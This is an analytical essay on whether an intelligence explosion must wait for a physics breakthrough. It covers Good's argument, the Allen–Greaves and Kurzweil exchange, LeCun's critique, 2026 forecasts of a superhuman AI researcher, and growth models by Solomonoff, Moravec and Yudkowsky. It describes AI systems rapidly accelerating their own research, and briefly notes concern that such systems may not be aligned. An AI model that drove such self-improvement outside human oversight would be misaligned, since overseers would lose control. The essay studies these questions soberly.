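# Does an intelligence explosion need a scientific breakthrough first? Physics research, faster chips and the order of events

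## What is the objection, and what does it assume?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that years of progress take months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a real possibility. AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them. At Anthropic, one of those companies, the share of research and development work that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

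One objection to an intelligence explosion is that faster chips need new physics, and an AI good enough to do new physics must already be so capable that faster chips can hardly be the cause. This is the sequencing objection, because it is about which event has to come first.

The objection is to an idea that is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restates this as a chain in which each generation of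 machines creates a more intelligent one.

A few years earlier, in *The Scientist Speculates*, Good (1962) imagined people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for slightly more money, a baby Newton. They would educate the baby Newton, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected "an explosive development in science" only after it had done so. The sequencing objection reverses this order, holding that some of the science has to come before the better machine.

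Another objection to Good's argument is that each improvement may yield too little. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) asked what would follow if designing machines were like chess, where exponential improvements in the input bring only linear improvements in the output. If intelligence grew at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it would reach roughly T log T after time T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. The sequencing objection is about the order of events, so it would still need an answer even if every improvement yielded a lot.

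### Loops, chips and transistors

In a feedback loop, the output of a process becomes an input to the same process. AI research becomes a feedback loop as soon as AI does some of the research, but that alone doesn't produce an explosion. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that engineers design chips with demanding software and better chips run that software more efficiently, yet this loop has never led to runaway progress in chips. It also gives an example of a weak loop, in which a firm that spends $10 million a year making widgets pays $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient. The firm saves $300,000 a year, so it takes more than sixteen years to recover the $5 million and never has the money to fund an accelerating series of such improvements.

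Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops that might drive an intelligence explosion. In the software loop, AI improves AI algorithms, data and training using existing chips. In the hardware loop, AI improves chip technology by taking over research and design at companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The better chips then yield more or better AI, which improves chips further. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, so the number of chips grows even if their quality stays the same.

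The loops take very different amounts of time to go round once. Forethought estimates that training a new leading AI model takes about three months. Getting a new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of the new chips takes many months, and building a new fab takes years. Forethought also expects AI to take over software research first, partly because hardware experiments happen in the physical world and partly because chip specialists pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, so AI developers can't easily collect it as training data. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has worked on these feedback loops for more than a decade, described another disadvantage of hardware in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards, while better software can run at once on every chip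 already installed.

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip calculates by turning billions of them on and off. Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of chip area. Higher density lets designers fit more calculating units on a chip of the same size, so it performs more operations per second. Moore's law is the observation that density doubles at fairly regular intervals.

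Hardware can get faster without getting denser, though. *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning Part 1* argues that people rely too heavily on Moore's law, which mostly tracks materials science, when most of the hardware gain in machine learning came from elsewhere. Its main example is the switch from ordinary processors to graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once. The switch immediately made both training and running AI several times faster.

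### The four premises

Written out in full, the objection has four premises:

1. An intelligence explosion needs faster hardware.
2. Faster hardware needs denser transistors.
3. Denser transistors need new physics.
4. Only an AI that is already very capable can find new physics.

No author seems to have published all four premises together. The closest statement from a named source comes from Richard Windsor, an analyst at Edison Investment Research, whom AIwire's *Artificial Super-Intelligence* (2017) quoted at length. Windsor listed three unsolved problems in AI software but called Moore's law "the real reason" that AI will not overtake humanity. He argued that superintelligence needs computers to keep improving exponentially for another 23 years, and that this improvement depended on doubling the number of transistors in a given area every 18 months. Below about 5 nanometres, the doubling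 would stop unless someone invented a new form of transistor, possibly as fundamental a change as the move from vacuum tubes to silicon. This argument covers premises 1 to 3, but Windsor did not address whether an AI might invent the new transistor.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* comes closer to premise 4. It argues that Moore's law is reaching its limits, then lists two possible answers, one of which is that AI will be smarter than people and "will figure it out". Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI*, a reply to the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes a similar circularity with factories instead of physics, in which the robots are supposed to come from factories built with resources that the robots have mined. But the full chain of premises, including premise 4, is a reconstruction, and it would be unfair to attribute it to any of these writers.

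Premise 1 does fit some arguments for an intelligence explosion. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, called faster hardware "most probably the quickest route to an intelligence increase", and argued that if improving its software proved difficult, an AI could always develop a faster machine to run on instead. More recent proponents mostly no longer rely on faster hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, observe that skeptics often focus on hardware limits, and answer that software improvements could drive an explosion with the stock of hardware held constant, through business-as-usual improvements and without a sudden jump. If they are right, premise 1 is false and the other three hardly matter. But Forethought gave the software loop only about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself,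 so premise 1 is in doubt but not refuted.

Premise 2 looks weaker than it did in 2017, even to people who are pessimistic about hardware. In *The End of GPU Scaling?*, Turck (2026) interviewed Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks physical constraints will hold AI back, and Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, who thinks developers still leave much of their current chips' performance unused. One of the constraints Dettmers stresses is moving data to and from memory, a hardware limit that packing transistors more tightly would not obviously fix.

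Premises 3 and 4 both use the phrase "new physics", and the argument works only if the phrase means the same thing in each. It could mean a new fundamental law, a physical effect or material that engineers have not used before (roughly what Windsor's new transistor would be), or just a new manufacturing process. Premise 3 is easiest to believe if the phrase means a manufacturing process, and premise 4 if it means a fundamental law, so a reader who accepts both may have agreed to two unrelated claims.

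The case for premise 4 usually rests on a view of how science advances. *AI and the doomsday scenario*, an essay from 2026, says that major advances come "by abrupt changes, not by continuous improvements", and that nobody can write down the numerical target that would lead a machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. The essay applies this view to technology as well as science. Its examples include planetary motion, relativity, quantum mechanics and evolution, but nothing from engineering, the field to which chip processes belong.

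Taken literally, premise 4 is also false, since humans found all the physics in the textbooks. A charitable reading is that the premise is only about AIs, and means that a weak AI can't find new physics but a very capable one can. Even then, human physicists are still at work, and a weak AI might help them.

### Two conclusions

Two conclusions are easy to confuse here. The blocking conclusion is that the explosion cannot start. The redundancy conclusion is that it can start, but the hardware loop adds nothing to it, because an AI able to find new physics no longer needs faster chips.

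Redundancy does not imply blocking, and one consistent counterexample is enough to show this. Suppose an AI company automates its own research, and for eighteen months its systems rework their own training methods on chips that people designed. Their ability climbs steeply. At the end of that period, one of the systems works out a new kind of transistor. The hardware loop contributed nothing to the climb, so the redundancy conclusion holds. But an explosion happened anyway, so the blocking conclusion fails.

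The two conclusions are hard to hold together. Blocking depends on premise 1, that an explosion needs faster hardware. Redundancy describes an AI that became very capable without AI-designed hardware and has no further use for it. If AI reached that level by rapidly improving AI on existing chips, premise 1 is false. If people brought it there slowly, premise 1 may still be true, but then the explosion has not happened yet and needs faster chips to begin, so the hardware loop is not redundant.

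Blocking also requires a premise that isn't among the four. Those four support the claim that there will be no explosion until there is an AI that can find new physics. To get from "not until" to "never", one has to add that only an explosion could produce such an AI. That seems hard to defend, since human researchers have been making AI systems more capable for decades without one. Redundancy also has an unstated premise, that an AI able to do new physics would gain nothing important from more computing power. But more computing power would at least let it run more copies of itself.

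### The reply from research throughput

The main reply is that a weak AI can speed up chip progress without making any great discovery, if that progress depends on research throughput, the amount of effective research work that people and machines together get through per unit of time. The AI only has to take on enough of the ordinary work that the whole field accomplishes more each year. Shulman made the general case in the interview with Patel. He argued that a tiny gain, such as a fax machine making an office 0.1% more productive, would not set off an explosion, but that AI raising researchers' productivity by 50% or 100% could, even if it still had weaknesses. In his illustration, help on that scale cuts the time in which software advances double effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it) from eight months to four, and the improved AI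 then gives a boost of more like 200%. AI that matched people at everything would arrive long after the explosion began, because an explosion "has to start with something weaker than that". On chips, Shulman cited a period in which computing per dollar improved a million-fold while the labour behind it grew 18-fold. These totals are consistent with large amounts of steady work driving the progress, though they can't rule out a few indispensable discoveries along the way. Loosemore also believed in an explosion but expected it to start later. He predicted only "growth as usual" until an AI could hold down a job in an AI research laboratory, because until then the depth and speed of human thought would still limit the pace of research.

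### A claim about minds

People sometimes confuse the sequencing objection with the claim that scientists must understand the mind before anyone can build a machine that surpasses it. Good accepted a mild form of this claim when he wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require understanding more about the human brain, human thought, or both. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves later argued for a much stronger form. *AI and the doomsday scenario* contains both the sequencing objection and the question of how people who have no idea of their own design could design better versions of themselves.

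The two claims are independent. A missing science of the mind could hold AI back even if chips became a thousand times faster, and completing that science would not shrink transistors. Shulman's version of the reply from research throughput is about chips and software that engineers already know how to improve, so someone who thinks AI still needs a theory of intelligence will want a different answer.

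## Must scientists understand intelligence before machines can exceed it?

In *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, published in October 2011, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made the best-known case that scientists must understand intelligence before machines can exceed it. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake human intelligence by about 2045, an event he called the singularity. Kurzweil based the date on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that chips and other information technologies improve exponentially. Allen and Greaves granted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming".

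Allen and Greaves argued that faster hardware by itself only runs existing software faster. A more intelligent machine needs more intelligent software, and they held that nobody could write it without a deep scientific account of how human cognition works. In 2011 scientists had hardly begun to develop one. The date of the singularity would therefore depend on the speed of brain science, however fast chips became.

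Allen and Greaves expected brain science to be slow because of what they called the complexity brake. The deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Closer study of the brain, for example, keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so scientists have to revise what they thought they had settled. The brake delays the task without making it impossible, because the brain is a finite set of neurons that obeys physical laws. Allen and Greaves concede in a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) that the rise in complexity will one day end for this reason.

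They also denied that discovery follows a smooth curve, arguing that most of it is slow laboratory work and that the insights that change a field come unexpectedly. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists some of their examples from neuroscience, such as long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons) and neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to rewire itself).

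AI Impacts, a research group, also broke the argument into numbered steps and found three routes to the software in it: understanding the brain, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were slow. They argued that a scan would not be enough to duplicate a brain. In a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compared this to simulating a bird's flight, which a programmer couldn't do from a complete diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together. Building from scratch looked slow to them because AI research seemed far from the goal, did not seem to be improving exponentially, and faced the same complexity brake. AI Impacts objected that they gave no measurements for any of this. Even if progress is slow and the goal is distant, it takes numbers to show that the work won't be finished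 by 2045.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied on 19 October in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book whose title the essay played on. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that reprints long passages from both sides, contains the more substantial points. Kurzweil thought that unpredictable technology projects add up to a predictable trend, just as the behaviour of a gas can be predicted very precisely from the laws of thermodynamics even though nobody can predict where a single molecule will go. He also thought that when one technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, researchers look harder for its successor.

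Kurzweil also argued that the brain is simpler than it looks. Its design has to fit into the genome, which by his count holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so much of its structure must be repeated. He estimated that the cortex has around a billion pattern-recognising units, and on this view scientists would need to understand the repeated unit and its wiring rather than every circuit separately.

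The comparison with gases is weak because a gas contains so many molecules that their individual oddities average out, whereas brain science may depend on a handful of insights. The blog post similarly objects that Kurzweil infers from the hard problems people have solved in the past that they will solve all the hard problems of the future. The genome limits how much information the brain's design contains, but a design that contains little information can still be hard to work out, just as some very short computer programs behave in ways that nobody has explained.

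Kurzweil agreed with Allen and Greaves that brain science would help. He wanted to find out how types and groups of neurons work and use the results to guide AI. But he remarked in passing that much of AI "has progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". That remark has held up better than the rest of the exchange. Six days before Kurzweil, Cannon (2011) had made the same point central to a reply, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand.

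### Capable machines without a theory

Nobody has since produced the theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary, but AI has become capable anyway, mostly in the form of large language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a long series of simple calculations governed by billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the network predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and a procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the prediction would have been closer to the real next word. After enough training, the network can translate, write programs and answer questions, although no engineer wrote rules for any of these tasks.

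Engineers need to understand the training procedure and have some way to score the results, but they don't need to understand the skill being trained. Natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how intelligence works.

Older AI did work the way Allen and Greaves imagined. In the expert systems of the 1980s, programmers wrote out a specialist's knowledge as rules. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports that such systems saved one computer manufacturer tens of millions of dollars a year, but people had to enter every rule, and the systems could not learn and broke down when anything unforeseen happened. Programmers can't write rules for a skill that nobody can describe, so the premise was correct for this kind of software, but it does not apply to software that learns.

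*Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* illustrates the gap between building and understanding with a cluster of about thirty neurons in the stomach system of crustaceans. Researchers have studied the cluster for decades and still can't fully explain how it works, yet a programmer can reproduce the rhythm it produces in one line of code. The essay also describes a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to find an electronic circuit of just 37 logic gates. The circuit did its job by strange means, apparently including electromagnetic effects between components, and it ran differently on nominally identical chips. Thompson did not try to explain in his paper how it worked. The makers of trained networks can likewise test what the networks do long before they can explain how the networks do it.

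In AI Impacts' scheme, language models count as AI built from scratch, so the wrong step in the argument was the estimate that AI research would improve slowly. The conclusion about 2045 is still open. There has been no singularity yet, and a defender of Allen and Greaves could say that today's systems are not the software they had in mind.

Other parts of the argument have held up. Conceptual advances in AI did come irregularly. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, came out of work on machine translation in 2017, and no one could have predicted it from a trend line in 2011. Scientists also still poorly understand why trained systems work, so developers mostly find out what a new model can do by training and testing it.

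### Does AI need one more breakthrough?

A few people still make the original claim. Eitan Azoff, an AI analyst, argues that the leap to superior machines will come from understanding how the brain encodes and moves information. Neuroscience News' *Unlocking the Brain’s “Neural Code” Could Lead to Superhuman AI* covers his book.

A more common claim today is that language models will stall short of human-like intelligence, and that reaching it will take a different kind of system. The most prominent advocate of this view is Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun considers language models a dead end and left Meta to pursue an alternative at a startup, AMI Labs. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he repeated in Paris in September 2026 that language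 models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence.

LeCun's main argument concerns the physical world. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) summarises a talk he gave in Seoul in October, in which he said that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* describes an interview in which he said that a typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person reading twelve hours a day would need 400,000 years to read them, but a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through sight and touch. LeCun called such a model a system with a gigantic memory and powers of retrieval, and denied that it invents new solutions.

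AMI Labs is developing world models, which learn from observation how the world behaves and can predict the results of an action. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese survey of the field, reports some evidence that language models lack this ability. In a 2024 study, researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi routes. It gave plausible routes but did badly as soon as it had to make a detour, apparently because it had learned descriptions of journeys without learning a map of the city. However, a model trained only on directions is weak evidence about the far larger systems of late 2026.

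The same survey quotes Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, who agrees that language models make many mistakes about space and physical scenes but thinks "world model" has become a label for everything current AI lacks. Researchers have not settled what a world model should represent, and they don't know whether representing physical reality would produce general intelligence. So even people who think something is missing can't yet say what the breakthrough would be.

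Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are not enough by themselves and that AI should combine them with symbolic methods, an older approach that he equates with ordinary computer programming. In a November 2026 interview reported by Infobae, he said that companies have been doing this since late 2023 without admitting it. Infobae's example is the harness, the conventional program that gives a model information and carries out its requests. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of its programming assistant, Claude Code. It had more than 500,000 lines of code, and one university study estimated that 98.4% of them were infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

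If Marcus is right, AI needed a familiar kind of engineering as well as bigger networks, and companies added it without waiting for a scientific discovery. His position therefore gives little support to the idea that science has to come first.

On a 2024 podcast, François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize for progress towards general intelligence, complained that language models are a dead end and that OpenAI set the field back by five to ten years, because money for them displaced other approaches. Afifi-Sabet repeats the remark in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, but it is too old to count as a verdict on current systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds roughly the opposite view. Infobae reports that in February 2026 he revisited his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods matter much less than computing power, data and the amount of training.

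In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, which is evidence against LeCun's claim that language models only retrieve. His point about the physical world has held up better, but it has limited bearing on an intelligence explosion. Research on AI software consists largely of writing code, running training experiments and reading the results, and a system can do all of that without physical skills such as folding a shirt. The software loop could therefore run even if LeCun is right about human-like intelligence. His objection is stronger against the hardware loop, which depends on work in laboratories and factories.

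### The forecasts of November 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

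Most of their methods extend a recent trend:

| What the forecasters extend | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The recent improvement in AI's "research taste" | By the end of 2027 |
| The level of automation in Anthropic's research and development | Late 2027 |
| Workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |

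The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz does not go as far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and has called for a pause.

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a lot in one year. At the end of 2025 it was predicting superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. A few months later, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Even their most aggressive August forecast gave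 less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they inferred in November. People who can be this surprised within three months do not have a good theory of the systems they are forecasting, and the next surprise could be a slowdown.

These forecasts also can't show whether AI needs another breakthrough, because extending a trend assumes that nothing will interrupt it. If language models are about to stall, the forecast dates are wrong. METR's estimate is better evidence because it concerns something that has already happened. It covers a single company and has a wide range, but if it is even roughly right, AI is speeding up AI research before anyone has found the new kind of system that LeCun wants.

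Poor understanding of intelligence may matter more for the safety of AI than for the speed of its progress. Engineers built these systems without a theory of intelligence, but may need one to control them. Lifland and colleagues want a pause because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, which means making it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

### Before the explosion or during it

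If LeCun is right, human-like intelligence needs an idea nobody has had yet. If AI can't speed up AI research until someone has that idea, an intelligence explosion can't start before then. But if existing systems can already speed up the research enough, the explosion can start first, and the idea may be one of its results. An idea that would have taken ten years at the historical pace would take about six at 1.7 times that pace, and a little over three at three times. A new kind of system based on the idea could then raise the pace again.

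This arithmetic assumes that the speed-up extends to research on new kinds of AI. METR's figure is for a company that mostly improves language models, and Chollet complained that such work takes money away from the alternatives. Allen and Greaves would add that insights don't arrive on schedule. That is true, but unpredictable insights can still come more often when people make more attempts.

The missing idea would block the explosion only if AI systems couldn't help anyone find it, even as assistants to human researchers. LeCun's arguments don't establish that AI systems can't help. A researcher at AMI Labs, for example, can use a language model to write the code for a world model.

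## How would faster chips make AI improve faster?

A better chip can run the same AI faster, run more copies of it for the same money, or train a larger successor in the same time. If AI also helps to design the chips, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The oldest mathematical arguments for an intelligence explosion are about speed and the number of copies, which anyone can measure without deciding how to measure intelligence.

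Chalmers calls the simplest version a speed explosion. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while people design the chips, and then equally capable AI systems take over the work. Their first doubling still takes two years. The AI designers then run on chips that are twice as fast, so they do two years' work in one. The next doubling takes six months, and the one after that takes three. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which approaches four years but never exceeds it. In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into those four years, and speed becomes infinite at a point mathematicians call a singularity.

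Chalmers found a short version of this calculation in a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later worked on the theory of intelligence explosions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky has since marked the essay as obsolete.

Chalmers says a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent, so either could happen without the other. A chess program that runs a thousand times faster, for example, can still only play chess. But he thinks the two work well together. If each new machine were twice as fast as the last and also 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years. He doesn't expect this to happen literally, because the laws of physics limit how fast anything can compute. But he thinks human brains are probably nowhere near those limits, which would leave room for a very large rise before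 the process stopped.

### The first equations

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked with the price of computing instead of its speed. At the time, the price of a given amount of computing power halved about every four years. He reasoned that cheaper computers would let people buy more artificial computer scientists, who would make computers cheaper still. His equations are:

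- dc/dt = Rx
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with the human community as 1. x is the amount of computing power a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on artificial scientists. In the first equation, the community grows with spending and with the computing power each dollar buys. In the second, x grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A, the constant of proportionality, at about 0.173, so that the human community alone would double x every four years.

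For any positive level of spending, c becomes infinite at a finite date. If a year's spending could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, that date is about four and a half years away. With a tenth of the spending it is about 11 years away, and with a hundredth a little over 21. A hundredfold cut in spending therefore delays the date less than fivefold, because most of the growth comes from falling prices. Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that his equations would break down before then, but he still thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold within 11 years.

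The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote an even simpler model. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that every addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies the speed of computers, V, so that V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, which is ordinary Moore's law. He then let computers add knowledge too, at a rate proportional to their speed:

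- dW/dt = 1 + V

In the equation dV/dt = V(1 + V), the 1 represents the contribution of people and the V added to it represents the contribution of computers. The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which becomes infinite at t = 0, the singularity. Well before then, the curve is almost identical to ordinary Moore's law, so someone extrapolating from it would have little reason to expect anything unusual. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, computers contribute a tenth as much as people about seven years before the singularity, and as much as people only two years before it.

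Moravec admitted that it was too optimistic to assume computing power grows exponentially with knowledge (V = e^W). That assumption fits improvements that multiply one another, such as an algorithm that halves the necessary computation and a circuit that doubles the number of logic gates in a given space. But new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so the gains don't all multiply. He then tried weaker assumptions. If computing power were proportional to knowledge, growth would be exponential, with no singularity. To his surprise, the singularity returned when he made computing power proportional to the square of knowledge.

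Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), he looked for the boundary between the two. He let a quantity grow at a rate equal to some power of itself. A power of 2 produces a singularity after one unit of time, a power of 1.1 after ten units and a power of 1.01 after a hundred. Any power above 1 eventually produces a singularity, but it can be so far off that it hardly matters.

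These results depend on machines' contributions keeping pace with their computing power. Hal Finney, quoted in Hanson's *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999), doubted they would, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating so many computers and people.

### Using computers and running on them

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared chip engineers' use of computers to buying a single bond and spending the interest, to explain why it has not set off an explosion. The buyer's income rises only once because the buyer reinvests none of the interest.

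Yudkowsky thought that Intel was in roughly this position. He guessed that if its engineers had to work with computers from 1998, the time between doublings might lengthen from 18 months to 19, and that with computers from 2018 it might shorten to 17. He then imagined that the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed, with robot hands and sensors that sped up along with them. The first doubling would take 18 months and the second would take nine. With chips from six doublings in the future, the engineers would do everything 64 times as fast.

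This picture assumes, as Yudkowsky does, that the pace of chip progress depends on the engineers rather than on calendar time, so faster engineers should beat the Moore's law trend. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil why his graph continued the historical trend smoothly past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil suggested that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the machines got better at improving them, but Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match.

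In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky also considered a case that matters a lot for the sequencing objection, in which chip progress stalls in 2020 and resumes only in 2030, after a hard-won breakthrough. Researchers who ran on chips would still need ten years of their own time to find it, but less time would pass for everyone else. If they were already running 64 times as fast as people, the ten years would pass in about eight weeks. How long a necessary breakthrough delays the hardware loop therefore depends on when it is needed. If chips stall before AI researchers have sped up at all, the delay is the full ten years.

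Yudkowsky said at the time that the scenario was not remotely realistic and that he was more interested in smarter minds than faster ones. By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's law to matter much. He thought an AI would do better to improve its algorithms or spread onto existing computers than to wait for a new generation of chips.

He also pointed out that the speed at which a processor carries out steps in sequence had hardly improved since 2004, although transistor density had continued to rise. The extra transistors mostly let a chip do more things at once. That helps to run more copies of an AI, but a thousand researchers working for a day can't always replace one researcher working for a thousand days. For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Yudkowsky noted that Intel had not tried to halve the time it took to produce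 new chips by hiring twice as many researchers.

### The part that cannot shrink

The four-year sum assumes that everything speeds up, but some of the work on a new chip is physical, and a faster mind does not make a furnace heat up sooner. Suppose that 18 months of the first two-year doubling are thinking and the other six are physical work that always takes six months. Only the thinking time halves with each doubling:

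| Doubling | Speed of the AI researchers | Time if everything speeds up | Time if six months are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1× | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2× | 1 year | 15 months |
| 3rd | 4× | 6 months | 10.5 months |
| 4th | 8× | 3 months | 8¼ months |
| 10th | 512× | 1.4 days | 6 months |
| All ten | | 4 years | 8 years |

Human researchers would need 20 years for the same ten doublings, which make chips about a thousand times as fast, while the AI researchers need about eight. After that, thinking takes almost no time, so chips keep doubling in speed about every six months, however fast the researchers become.

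This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share p of a job gets s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the table, p is 0.75. Researchers who think twice as fast finish a doubling only 1.6 times as fast, and those who think eight times as fast finish it 2.9 times as fast. As s grows, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 4 here. The limit would be 100 for a project that is 99% thinking and 2 for one that is half thinking.

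The share of fixed time varies greatly between fields. Yudkowsky put theoretical mathematics at one extreme, because its pace depends almost entirely on how fast mathematicians think, and high-energy physics near the other, because physicists wait years for particle accelerators. He argued that most laboratories are closer to mathematics than they look. A laboratory that closes at night so its staff can sleep must be short of researchers' time rather than instrument time, whereas astronomers schedule every minute on a big telescope.

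Instruments could also get faster. Researchers have had little reason to build much faster ones while slow human brains limited the pace of research. Yudkowsky expected investment to shift to instruments once they became the limit. He conceded that building new instruments takes far longer than rewriting an algorithm, so they could still limit progress for a while.

### Does chip design wait for computers?

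Computing time might be one of the parts that can't shrink. Jed Harris, who had spent two years in process engineering at Intel, raised this possibility in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He disputed Yudkowsky's guess that old computers would barely slow Intel down, and said that chip progress speeds up nearly in proportion to the available computing power.

Harris's main example was the critical path, the slowest chain of operations on a chip, which limits the speed of the whole chip. Engineers simulate the chip's physics to find these chains and check their fixes. A better simulation lets them leave a smaller margin for error. Harris estimated that design cycles would run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future. Yudkowsky said he hadn't known how heavily Intel depended on physical simulation.

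Harris made an exception for the manufacturing process, which determines how small the transistors can be and so how many fit on a chip. Developing a process takes a lot of physical experimentation, much of which better computers wouldn't speed up, so he conservatively assumed no gain there. On his account, extra computing power speeds up chip design much more clearly than it raises transistor density. He thought Intel would use the extra power to try more radical designs with the transistors it had, such as chips on which far more of the transistors are active at once.

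Simulation does not simply get faster along with the chips, because engineers have to simulate the next chip on the current one, and the next chip is always more complicated. Harris said that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, because the complexity used up the extra speed.

A critic of Harris later calculated that if each year of chip progress includes one month of simulation that nothing can shorten, replacing the people with infinitely fast AI would reduce the year to that month and make progress 12 times as fast. The critic considered this pretty fast, but not an overnight explosion. If the AI researchers were only ten times as fast as people, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of about 5.7 times.

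The same critic doubted that simulation had set the pace of Moore's law. If the simulations had to run on one fast processor, chip progress should have slowed when processors stopped getting faster in the mid-2000s, but it didn't. If they could run on many processors at once, Intel could have bought more computers and improved its chips faster than the trend. Harris replied that software for many processors is hard to write and harder to change, although programmers had gradually improved at it. Another commenter found it implausible that they had improved at exactly the rate needed to sustain Moore's law.

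The critics are probably right about the past, but that doesn't settle what would happen with AI researchers. A month of simulation hardly matters next to eleven months of human work, but it would become the main limit if AI did that work in a day. But an AI that programs well could also rewrite the simulations to run on many processors, which would shorten them too.

### When growth becomes infinite, and when it is only fast

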